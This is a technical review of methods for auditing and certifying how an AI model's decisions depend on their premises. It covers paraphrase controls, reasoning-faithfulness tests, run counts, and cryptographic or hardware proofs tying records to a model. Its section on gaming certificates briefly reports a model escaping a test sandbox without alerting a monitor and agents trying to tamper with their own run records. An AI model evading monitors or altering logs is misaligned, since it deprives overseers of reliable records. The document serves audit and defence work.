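In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The first rate alone therefore doesn't establish that the model is sensitive to gender. Any edit to a premise also changes the wording, so the auditor has to find out how much of the effect comes from the wording alone.

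The control must also change about as much text as the edit does. A small Llama model changed 6% of its decisions on whether patients could manage at home when Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the text of clinical cases, and 14% when they paraphrased 60%. A control that rewrote the whole file would therefore make the effect of a one-word change to the income look small.

They then re-examined a study that had found two Llama models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Of 120 tests against paraphrases of matching size, only 5 showed a significant effect, and all 5 concerned colourful language and the smaller model. The procedure can detect a strong effect, however. When they asked "Is this patient male?" and swapped the gender, the models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time.

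Repeated runs do not replace a paraphrase control. In 14 of 24 comparisons, editing the premise changed the answers by more than the model's random variation, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues add that a paraphrase may accidentally alter the meaning, which would make the control too strict. A premise may therefore have affected the answers even if editing it changed them no more than a paraphrase did.

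A single control probe may still happen to use a rewording that changes the model's answers. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a Llama model whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. The answer was yes in 87.0% of runs, and in 94.8% for a trivially different version that used "R.A." With 168,700 runs of each version, the difference was far too large to be due to chance. With enough runs, an auditor will find a difference in responses between almost any two wordings.

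Acharyya and colleagues therefore compare the altered question with a set of harmless rewordings. They estimate how often the model answers "yes" to each version, find the rewording whose rate is closest to that of the altered question, and report a change only if the gap between those two rates exceeds a threshold. Suppose the benefits model approves four reworded files in 91%, 94%, 96% and 97% of runs, and approves the file with the higher income in 11%. The smallest gap is 80 points, so wording is an unlikely explanation. Adding rewordings makes a false alarm less likely, but it also increases the probability that a small gap will arise by chance and hide a real effect.

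The auditor can generate controls by rule. *LGMT* (2026) lists changes that preserve the logic of a set of premises, such as reordering them, repeating one, adding an irrelevant one, or splitting a compound premise in two. These changes may still affect the model's behaviour. Acharyya and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering independent premises changed performance by up to 30%.

An auditor can check a set of controls by testing whether they shift answers in a consistent direction. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) ran 26 models 30 times on each statistics question and 30 times on a version with added context, and the differences in correct answers between the two versions centred on zero. The added context therefore did no systematic harm, though some additions could have helped and others hurt by similar amounts.

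### Testing the reasons a model gives for a decision

Several studies apply similar tests to decisions like the benefit ruling. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) examined models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the model again. The best of the ordinary language-model systems reversed its decision in 65.0% of cases. Another did so in 48.9% of cases, or 57.7% when instructed to list everything that would have to change.

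In many of these cases, then, the stated reasons were not enough to explain the rejection. The model might have ignored them or relied on another reason that it left out. Some of the edits may also have been faulty, since a language model helped check the edited records.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) used a similar test with a control. A model chose one candidate and named a fact that a rival's profile lacked. The experimenter then added either the missing fact or an irrelevant sentence to the rival's profile. The missing fact had a significantly larger effect, and this remained true whichever model the analysis left out. Another comparison in the study was significant only when Mistral was included. Without it, the p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect) rose to 0.30. An average across models is therefore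 weak support for a certificate about one of them.

CHIVE, the system presented in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), automatically looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a function called randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. The code named the two inputs "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

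Two features of CHIVE would suit an audit certificate. It fixes one yes-or-no question about the behaviour before the experiments begin and uses that question to score every run, so nobody can adjust the scoring to fit the results. Karvonen and colleagues also labelled an edit as having an effect only if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by at most 15. They left results in between unlabelled, which reduces the number of edits that could be mislabelled by chance.

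They also had another agent redo each edit from a short description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and about 90% of the results held up. This is stronger evidence than rerunning the identical prompt because it shows that the effect doesn't depend on one particular wording. They tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could help another model predict these results without running the experiments, but none of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone.

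### Changing the model's own reasoning

An auditor can also edit what the model wrote about the file instead of the file itself. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve models fill in a checklist or similar structure before answering. They chose tasks in which the checklist fully determines the answer, such as adding up the points on a marking scheme, so that only one answer would be correct after each edit.

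On a fact-checking task, the models' verdicts matched their checklists about 72% of the time on average, but only about 49% matched both before and after an edit. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did especially badly when predicting the output of computer code, falling from 74% to 16%. It could probably work out the answer from the code and ignore the edited steps.

The models also followed edits that introduced errors into a correct checklist more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. This is a problem for a benefits office that expects the model's ruling to change when a caseworker corrects its checklist. When Somov and colleagues had an external program calculate the answer from the checklist, most of the problem disappeared.

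Free-form reasoning is harder to interpret. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested twelve open models on 7,186 problems by inserting a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of their reasoning. It counted a result as faithful if the model's reasoning and answer agreed both with and without the insertion, and if the insertion changed the position taken in either the reasoning or the answer. By this standard, 49.7% of results were unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and the answer disagreed.

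A test that fails a model whenever its answer stays the same after a premise is changed would also fail a model that notices the flaw, says so and keeps its original answer. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, treat this behaviour as a strength. They made seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine models, including false facts and wrong steps, and sampled eight continuations each time. The models usually recovered and reached the right answer. An unchanged answer can therefore mean that the model ignored the edited step or that it read and rejected it. To tell these apart, the auditor has to save the text that follows the edit.

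von Recum and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the reasoning made the models less accurate. It tended to remove expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", which help models catch their own errors. A reworded chain of thought is thus a poor control unless the auditor checks that it keeps these expressions.

The timing of the edit also matters. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used models' internal activity to estimate when the models had settled on an answer. Replacing text written after that point changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, a difference consistent with chance. If such a late edit has no effect, the income in the file may still have mattered earlier.

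Text edits can also exaggerate dependence, because the model may notice that its reasoning has become inconsistent and adjust. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that the exaggeration was greatest on the easiest of their lookup puzzles, at 20 percentage points, and they recommend treating scores from text edits as upper limits. Their advice applies to claims about the model's written steps. Changing the income in the file directly tests a claim that the ruling depends on it.

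### How many runs a certificate needs

The auditor sees how often the model approved in a sample of runs and wants to know its true approval rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be. For n independent runs and any margin t:

P(observed rate differs from true rate by t or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, the auditor sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for t, which gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), or about √(1.84/n). A claim of dependence compares two rates, each with its own error. With n runs of each version, the margin for the difference is √(ln 40 / n):

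| Runs of each version | Margin for one rate | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The sample claim about the benefits model is that approvals fall by at least 50 percentage points, and the auditor observed a fall of 85. With 100 runs of each version, the true fall is at least 66 points, which supports the claim. With 20 runs and the same observed fall, the guaranteed fall is only 42 points, and a checker should reject the claim as unproved. The sample claim's 7-point margin is narrower than the 19 points here because it comes from a common approximation that accounts for the observed rates, and rates near 0% or 100% vary less from sample to sample. Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the 19 points, does not account for this, but it holds for any true rates and any number of runs.

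Small effects take many runs to establish. For a difference of 3.7 percentage points, like the one by religion in the loan decisions, the auditor would need about 2,700 runs of each version to bring the margin of error below the effect.

### Allowing for many tests

An auditor who tests many premises will find some effects by chance. Testing 1,031 pairs of step and premise at the 5% level would produce about 52 false alarms even if no step depended on any premise. Nakamura ran each probe only once and did no significance test on individual pairs, but random variation in GPT-4o's output still caused 36 of the 39 false reports. Those 36 are about 5% of the roughly 710 scored pairs with no real dependency.

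Nakamura suggests running each probe three times and taking the majority result. If a conclusion changes by chance in 5% of runs, and the runs are independent, the majority result will change by chance only about 0.7% of the time. That would reduce the 52 false alarms to about 7.

The Bonferroni correction, which Yang and colleagues applied to each group of 12 tests, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 12 tests, each has to pass at about 0.4% instead of 5%. The study of rejected candidates used Holm's less strict version, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and tests the first at 5% divided by 12, the next at 5% divided by 11, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

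Either correction is valid only if the certificate lists every test the auditor ran, including those that found nothing. Correcting requires only a modest number of extra runs. If the tests are independent, testing all five premises of the benefit ruling at the 5% level gives up to a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Bonferroni's correction lowers the level to 1% for each premise. With 100 runs of each version, this widens the margin for the difference from 19 to 23 points, so the true effect of the income is still at least 62 points.

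## Tying the records to a particular model and run

A tribunal can use the saved replies to check the auditor's counts of 96 approvals at 18,000 and 11 at 22,000, but someone could have typed those replies by hand before hashing them.

Genuine replies may also come from the wrong model. A provider can save money by serving a smaller model, or the same model with its weights rounded to fewer digits (quantisation), and users may not notice. Accidental faults can also go unnoticed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back.

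A record therefore has to identify the weights, the settings, the reply and the full input, including any instructions that the provider adds to the user's text. There are four main ways to supply this evidence:

| Method | What the verifier receives | What the verifier checks | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature | The transcript and a signed statement naming the model | The signature matches the provider's public key | The provider is honest and knows what it ran |
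| Replay | The transcript, the settings, the random seed and a copy of the model | The copy gives the same reply, exactly or nearly | The copy is the model that the provider runs |
| Trusted hardware | The transcript and a report from the chip | The report names the expected software and weights | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to tampering |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The transcript, a commitment to the weights and a proof | The proof is valid for that commitment | The cryptography, and the formal description of the model |

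### Signed statements from the provider

To sign a file digitally, the provider computes a signature with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the signature belongs to that file. For each run of the benefits model, the provider could sign a receipt containing the time, the settings, and hashes of the weights, the input and the reply.

Signed receipts would prevent an auditor who doesn't have the secret key from inventing replies, and the provider could not later deny having sent them. However, the verifier would still have to trust the provider about which weights produced the reply, and the provider may want the audit to go well. An honest provider can also sign a false receipt. During Anthropic's bug, a receipt would have named the right model while faulty software chose the tokens.

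Ordinary logs are weaker evidence. According to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an article by the technology company noze, logging is off by default on Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts AI models. When a customer turns it on, the log records the input and output but doesn't prove which weights the service used. Some companies offer more. The hosting company Phala (2026) lists a signed receipt with hashes and a report from the hardware for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

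### Replaying the run

A verifier with a copy of the model can rerun it. The software typically chooses each token by adding a separate random number to each possible token's score and picking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence, so the same model, input and seed should give the same reply.

Two runs of the same model on the same input often don't give identical results, because computers round after each addition and the result can depend on the order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The chips that run language models split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests the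 chip is handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

A model can give different replies to the same input even when it makes no random choices, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-235B received the same input 1,000 times, picked the most probable token at every step, and gave 80 different replies. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, but hosted models did not. Some of the newest hosted models don't let the user set the amount of randomness.

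**Replay with a tolerance.** The method in *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues) allows for these differences. The verifier gives a trusted copy of the model the whole transcript, including the reply, and the model computes the scores for every position at once. This uses fewer computing resources than generating the reply again, but estimates of the saving vary. *DiFR* estimates that the check runs three to five times as fast as normal generation, while *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such a check uses about 1% of the resources of the original run.

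At each position, the verifier adds the random numbers from the shared seed and compares its preferred token with the recorded one:

gap = (score + T × noise) for the verifier's token − (score + T × noise) for the recorded token

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choices are. The gap is zero if the tokens agree. Suppose that, where the ruling begins, the verifier's totals are 4.42 for "not" and 4.40 for "eligible", and the transcript has "eligible". The gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain, though it probably couldn't explain a gap of 3. The verifier limits the influence of extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on runs known to be honest.

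Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly separate honest runs from runs of a model with weights rounded to 4 bits. It was less sensitive when the provider and verifier used different chips. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the normal differences between two types of chip made it hard to detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

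An average over hundreds of tokens is good for detecting the wrong model, but a single word can decide a benefit ruling. In the example above, an honest replay would produce a refusal where the original run produced an approval. A dishonest auditor could also change only that word, and the matching tokens around it would keep the average gap small. The checker should therefore separately examine the gap at the word that states the ruling.

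**Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers.** The provider can also send a compressed sample of the numbers the network computed, which the verifier can compare with the same sample from a trusted copy of the model. With this method, Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit rounding. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that models gave to possible next tokens. Scores from the same model differed by at most 10.9 in total between runs, while those from altered models differed by at least 471. The comparison detected even one further step of training on a single text. To keep the provider from telling which tokens are the test, this method requires it to run the model on an encrypted prompt, which slows the model down.

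A matching fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any reply, run the model over it and get a perfect match. An invented "not eligible" ruling would pass too. A shared seed prevents this, as long as nobody can try many seeds and keep the one that gives the ruling they want.

**Exact replay.** Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that verifiers don't have to accept approximate matches. Two widely used programs for running models gave identical results, down to the last bit, when Cankaya kept the following the same:

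- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the rounded form that the provider uses
- the way the provider divides the model among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests that the chip processes together at each step

Usually only the last of these changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one number per step. The exceptions came from a few routines for models with heavily rounded weights. In these routines, parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

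The verifier doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA chips. In one test on part of Qwen3-4B, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched. The program doesn't yet handle other manufacturers' chips or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Cankaya says most leading models are of this type.

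A provider can also use software whose results don't depend on how many requests it handles together. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models, have adopted this approach. Cankaya cites a slowdown of about 20% for an early version, though the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little slowdown for its own.

The verifier can replay a random sample of the runs. If a share p of the records is false, k checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. This makes a large effect hard to fake. Suppose the model approves everyone, and the auditor wants to show that approvals fall by 50 percentage points. The auditor has to replace at least 50 of the 100 replies at 22,000 with invented refusals. If the verifier picks five of those 100 runs at random after receiving the records and replays them, it has about a 97% chance of catching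 the auditor.

All of this requires a copy of the model, which a commercial provider may refuse to share. Someone also has to keep the exact weights and software for as long as an applicant can appeal, even if the provider withdraws the model.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors provide a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change it. The hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that depends on the manufacturer. This signed report of which software is running is called an attestation. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expects.

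noze gives two examples from AI companies. Google's Private AI Compute gives a server its credentials only if the server's attestation matches Google's internal reference values. In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs described a design in which a separate server releases keys only to a machine that has started up with the expected software. They called it an early sketch. In both cases the check takes place inside the company's own system. A tribunal would need the provider to publish the software, or to let someone independent inspect it, because otherwise the hash wouldn't tell the tribunal anything about what the software does.

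The software loads the weights as data, so the program in the protected environment should hash them separately and include that hash in its report, along with hashes of the input and reply. The auditor could also run the whole audit there, including the probes and the program that scores the replies. The tribunal could then confirm that a known program had tested a known model, without receiving the weights or trusting the auditor's count. The model would run as usual because it wouldn't have to compute a mathematical proof.

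The tribunal would still have to trust the chip. noze notes that NVIDIA's documentation for its H100 chip excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the chip's protection. This exclusion is serious for an audit because a provider with its own data centre has physical access to the machines. Yunxiao Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, writes that such protected environments are also vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as how long an operation takes. An attacker who obtained the signing key this way could sign reports for runs that never happened.

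### How a zero-knowledge proof covers a run

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can keep the weights secret and the verifier doesn't have to trust the provider's hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then sends each reply with a proof that a model with those weights produces that reply from the given input.

*NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) describes one way to tie records to a particular model. The provider divides the model's weights into pieces and hashes each piece. It then hashes the hashes together in groups until one value is left, and publishes that value, called the Merkle root. Changing any weight would change the root. The provider can later prove that it used the right piece of the weights without revealing any of them.

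A language model processes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The provider proves each layer separately. The proof for layer 5, for example, shows that the layer used the committed weights to turn one hidden list into another. The provider also publishes a commitment to each list. The verifier uses these commitments to confirm that the list leaving layer 5 is the one entering layer 6, and so on from the applicant's file to the ruling. Without this check, the provider could give a valid proof for every layer even if the layers had been run on unrelated numbers.

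Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication, and the proof can avoid repeating it in a similar way to Freivalds's test. In Yunxiao Wang's system, a random number z combines many results into one. Suppose a layer receives the numbers 2 and 3, and its weights have the rows (1, 4) and (5, 2). The outputs are:

2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17

2 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 14

If z is 10, the combined output is 17 + 14 × 10 = 157. The rows of weights combine to 1 + 4 × 10 = 41 and 5 + 2 × 10 = 25. Multiplying these by the inputs and adding gives 2 × 41 + 3 × 25 = 157, so the outputs pass. The wrong outputs 7 and 15 would also pass when z is 10, because 7 + 15 × 10 is 157. The provider therefore has to fix the outputs before learning z, and z has to come from a range so large that wrong outputs are extremely unlikely to pass by chance. In practice, the provider obtains z by hashing its own commitments, so it can't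 choose a convenient value.

Other steps in the model use functions that are hard to express as sums and products. NanoZK stores each function in a table with 65,536 entries and proves that every input and output used appears in the table.

These systems generally work with whole numbers, so the provider first has to round the model's numbers. Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve*, the code page for one such system, reports that a rounded version of GPT-2 gave results at least 99.6% similar to the original's. Even a difference that small could change a borderline ruling. The office would have to use the rounded model for real applicants too, or the proof would be about a slightly different model from the one that ruled on their cases.

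### How fast providers can prove a run

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a run of GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its smallest version has 124 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation that covers only a single token.

DeepProve covers every token in a reply. Gailly and colleagues report speeds of about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, with verification in 1 to 3.7 seconds. They don't specify the size of the Gemma 3 model alongside the headline figure, and the family ranges from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also report 1,855 tokens a minute with the work spread over several machines, but don't name the model in their summary of the results. The Gemma 3 and multi-machine figures are therefore not good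 evidence of how DeepProve would perform on a large model.

The rates also depend on the hardware and the length of the text. Lagrange Labs reports 67 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 27 for Gemma 3 on a server with a 24-core processor, using sequences of 512 tokens. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used DeepProve on much shorter texts. Sixteen tokens took 104 seconds with GPT-2 small (about nine tokens a minute), 222 with GPT-2 medium and 526 with GPT-2 large. Much of the proving time is fixed, since going from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the time by only about 1.8. The applicant's file also counts towards the length, so a one-word ruling on a long file still needs a long proof.

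Proving a whole transcript at once is much faster than proving each token separately. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves the finished transcript in one pass. This works because each token depends only on the tokens before it, so the calculation for the 50th token is the same whether or not the 51st exists yet. For a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, proving took 0.40 seconds per token and verification took 0.42 seconds, compared with 4,361 seconds for zkGPT. Karvonen and colleagues had dismissed zero-knowledge proofs as impractical, citing an estimate of 18 days for 2,000 tokens with an earlier system, zkLLM, but that estimate assumes a separate 803-second proof for each token.

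zkAgent also covers the results of software tools, which matters if the benefits model fetches the income from a database. Otherwise, the provider could prove that the model had responded correctly to an income of 22,000 when the database had returned 18,000. zkAgent requires a further proof either that the data came from an authenticated connection to the source or that the tool's program ran correctly. This doesn't show that the database itself is right. In a test on a real coding assistant, the full proof took 99.74 seconds and verification took 0.28.

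Published speeds can be misleading when they mix measurements with projections. An early version of NanoZK, *NANOZK*, reported proofs in 43 seconds and verification in 23 milliseconds for models "on GPT-2 scale". The later version explains that the 43 seconds covers only one part of one layer, including setup. The width of a model is the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token, which is 768 for the small version of GPT-2:

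| | Measured on an ordinary processor | Projected at width 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward part of one layer | 6.3 s, or 43 s with setup, at width 768 | – |
| Attention part of one layer | 184 s at width 256 | About 25 s |
| One whole layer | 94 s at width 128 | About 68 s |
| Proving all 12 layers | – | 14 minutes, or 2 minutes on 12 graphics chips |
| Verifying 12 layers | 41 s at widths up to 256 | 6 minutes, or 30 s with 12 parallel threads |

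The projected times for single layers are lower than some of the measured ones because the projections assume a graphics chip 15 to 30 times faster. NanoZK includes no measurement of a full GPT-2 proof, so it is weaker evidence of practical speed than DeepProve or zkAgent.

Other systems handle larger models. *Sable* (2026) reports proofs for Qwen2.5-32B at a rate equivalent to about 0.02 seconds per token, but these proofs are not zero-knowledge and so don't guarantee that the weights stay secret. It also describes FlashProve, which is zero-knowledge and achieves a similar speed per active parameter on a much larger mixture-of-experts model. The start-up Attestable claims 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, but noze reports that the company has not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the test.

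Proving is still much slower than running the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts proving time in published systems at about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Where researchers also reported the time for an ordinary run, proving took roughly 10 to 1,000 times as long.

A provider can reduce the computation needed by proving only a random sample of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves selected layers and includes one run of Llama-2-70B. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers, then reveals a few along random paths from the output back to the input. This method takes milliseconds instead of minutes but gives a weaker guarantee.

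With either method, the verifier must choose the sample after the provider has committed to the calculation. If the verifier checks half the layers of each run, a provider that tampered with one layer in a single run would escape detection half the time. If it tampered with that layer in ten runs, it would escape detection in about one in a thousand audits. Sampling therefore works better for an audit whose result depends on many runs than for a dispute about a single run.

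### Gaps between the proof and the claim

A certificate can mislead people about how a model behaves in use even when its proof is valid. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined schemes in which a provider proves that a secret model has a property such as accuracy or fairness. Many of these schemes test the model only on a fixed set of examples. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider could manipulate the training data and, without breaking the cryptography, certify a model as over 99% accurate on the audit set when it was less than 30% accurate on new examples of the same kind.

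This gap affects general dependence claims more than claims about a single file. The sample claim concerns one applicant's file, which the auditor tests directly. If the auditor instead tested 50 files and claimed that the model's rulings generally depend on income, the provider might have trained the model to behave well on those 50.

Luck and colleagues give formal security definitions that require the certified result to hold beyond the audit set. They also give a general protocol template and prove that it meets these definitions. As a simple precaution, an auditor can choose the test files at random after the provider has committed to the weights, so that the provider can't train the model for those files.

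The verifier also relies on the formal description of the model being correct. NanoZK's security theorem assumes that the statement proved for each layer matches what the layer is supposed to do. If a programmer left a step out of that statement, the proof could be valid for the wrong calculation.

Some proof systems also need public parameters that somebody generates in advance, and anyone who kept the secret numbers used to generate them could forge proofs. The experiments in *Seal, Then Sample* used test parameters generated locally. That is reasonable for measuring speed, but a tribunal would need parameters from a process that the provider didn't control.

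### Covering the probes as well as the ruling

A valid proof of the original ruling shows only that the committed model received this applicant's file and wrote "eligible". To support the claim about income, the evidence must also cover the runs at 22,000.

If the model always picks the most probable token and its arithmetic is exactly repeatable, two runs can be enough. The provider proves that the model approves the file with an income of 18,000 and refuses it with an income of 22,000, using the same commitment both times. Once the verifier confirms that the files differ only in the income and the payslips that match it, the two proofs are a witness for the claim.

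If the model makes random choices, the certificate needs evidence for all 200 runs and the control probes, because the claim is about rates. Every run must use the same weights, software and settings. Otherwise, approvals might have fallen because the provider changed the model between the two sets of runs. The original ruling needs the same evidence, because the audit might have tested a different model from the one that ruled on this applicant. The auditor should also commit to the seeds in advance, so that nobody can run each version 300 times and report only the 100 runs that best support the claim.

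If the provider recorded the seed of the original ruling and can replay it exactly, the auditor can also rerun that ruling with the same random numbers and only the income changed. This isn't possible with a hosted model whose output varies unpredictably, such as GPT-4o. The rerun gives a definite answer for that seed, but another seed might give a different one, so this test adds to the approval rates but doesn't replace them.

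None of these methods replaces the check on the altered files. If a faulty script changed the applicant's name instead of the income, all 200 runs could still have valid signatures, attestations or proofs.

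## How a certificate can be gamed, and what defends it

A certificate can mislead even if every record in it is genuine and the files differ only in income. The auditor may have left out the runs that went badly. The provider may have trained the model to pass this test, or the model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. A checker can't detect any of this from the finished records alone, so most of the defences have to be in place before the first probe.

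### Choosing which results to report

Suppose a premise has no effect, but a probe still changes the answer by chance 10% of the time. An auditor who tries 20 probes and mentions only the successes has a good chance of having something to report:

P(at least one apparent success) = 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

| Probes tried | Chance of at least one apparent success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
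| 20 | 88% |

A 10% error rate is realistic for a weak claim. If a model approves half of all files regardless of income, approvals will fall by at least 10 percentage points between two batches of 100 runs about 9% of the time. But the sample claim requires a fall of 50 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this happening by luck is below 1 in 70 billion for each pair of batches, so trying 20 pairs would hardly help.

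Discarding individual runs is far more effective. Suppose a model approves a file in 80% of runs, whatever the income. If the auditor sets the income to 22,000 and runs the file 500 times, about 100 runs will end in refusal. The auditor could report only those runs and claim that approvals fell from 80% to zero, and every reported record would have a valid signature or proof.

A company that can veto publication can suppress a whole audit. In October 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but redacted nothing. This disclosure is useful, but readers would never see one in a vetoed review. A public list that records each audit before it starts would at least show which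 audits had produced no report.

### Choosing how to score the results

An auditor can also keep every run and adjust the normalisation until the result looks right. Young found that the choice of scoring method can change the result considerably. Rescoring is also cheap. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge all 10,276 cases, and the keyword search cost nothing. Because rescoring uses saved replies, a log of the tested model's runs would not show how many methods an auditor had tried.

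Some of the benefits model's replies are hard to classify, such as "appears to qualify, subject to confirmation of savings". If 30 of the 100 replies at each income are like this, counting them as approvals at 18,000 and refusals at 22,000 would add 30 points to the effect. The sample claim prevents this by counting any reply other than the two fixed rulings as a failed run.

An auditor can also game a certificate by waiting to see the results before choosing which runs to count, then reporting the more convenient figure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without alerting a monitor. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out in the weakest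 sandbox. It refused to try in 64% of all episodes, so it succeeded in about 16% of all episodes. The 45% figure is better for judging the monitor, and the 16% figure is better for judging how often the model escapes.

### Registering the claim and accounting for every run

Advance registration removes most of this freedom. Before the first probe, the auditor commits to a document containing the claim, the probes, the number of runs, the scoring program and any correction for multiple tests. An independent service records the date. Afterwards the auditor discloses the document. The checker confirms that it matches the commitment and runs the registered scoring program on the replies. The auditor can still report other analyses but must label them as unregistered.

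Registration works well against tuned scoring if someone compares the report with the registration. For example, Koomullil's contradiction certificate wrongly blocked far more answers at the registered setting than at the more lenient one.

Registration doesn't stop an auditor from running the tests before registering the claim, or from registering twenty claims and disclosing only one. The list of registrations therefore has to be public, even if their contents are secret at first, and the auditor needs a complete log of the runs.

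The provider's server can keep such a log by numbering each request and storing a hash of the previous entry with it. Entry 57 then contains the hash of entry 56, which contains the hash of entry 55. If anyone deletes or changes entry 56, entry 57 no longer matches. The provider publishes the newest hash at regular intervals so that it can't later rebuild the whole chain. The auditor has to explain every entry:

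| Log entries | Contents | Treatment in the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Pilot runs to test the software | Listed but not counted |
| 13–112 | File with an income of 18,000 | Counted |
| 113–212 | File with an income of 22,000 | Counted |
| 213–312 | Control probes | Counted separately |

If the log has 800 entries and the certificate accounts for only 312, the checker rejects the certificate. An auditor could label the other 488 entries as pilot runs, but the verifier would then see an unusually long pilot and could ask to read it.

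The tested model must not be able to write to the log. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own run records, although METR found no evidence that they succeeded in altering their reasoning.

A log is complete only for the server that keeps it, so it can't rule out rehearsal elsewhere. The auditor might have a second account, the provider can run a private copy, and anyone can download an open-weight model and rehearse on their own machine. The audit should therefore also make rehearsal less useful.

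### Choosing probes after the model is fixed

As in Freivalds's matrix test, the random choice should come last. An audit can follow this order:

1. The provider commits to the weights and settings.
2. The auditor registers a rule that defines a large pool of probes.
3. At a time fixed in the registration, a public source produces a random number.
4. A registered program uses the number to pick probes from the pool.

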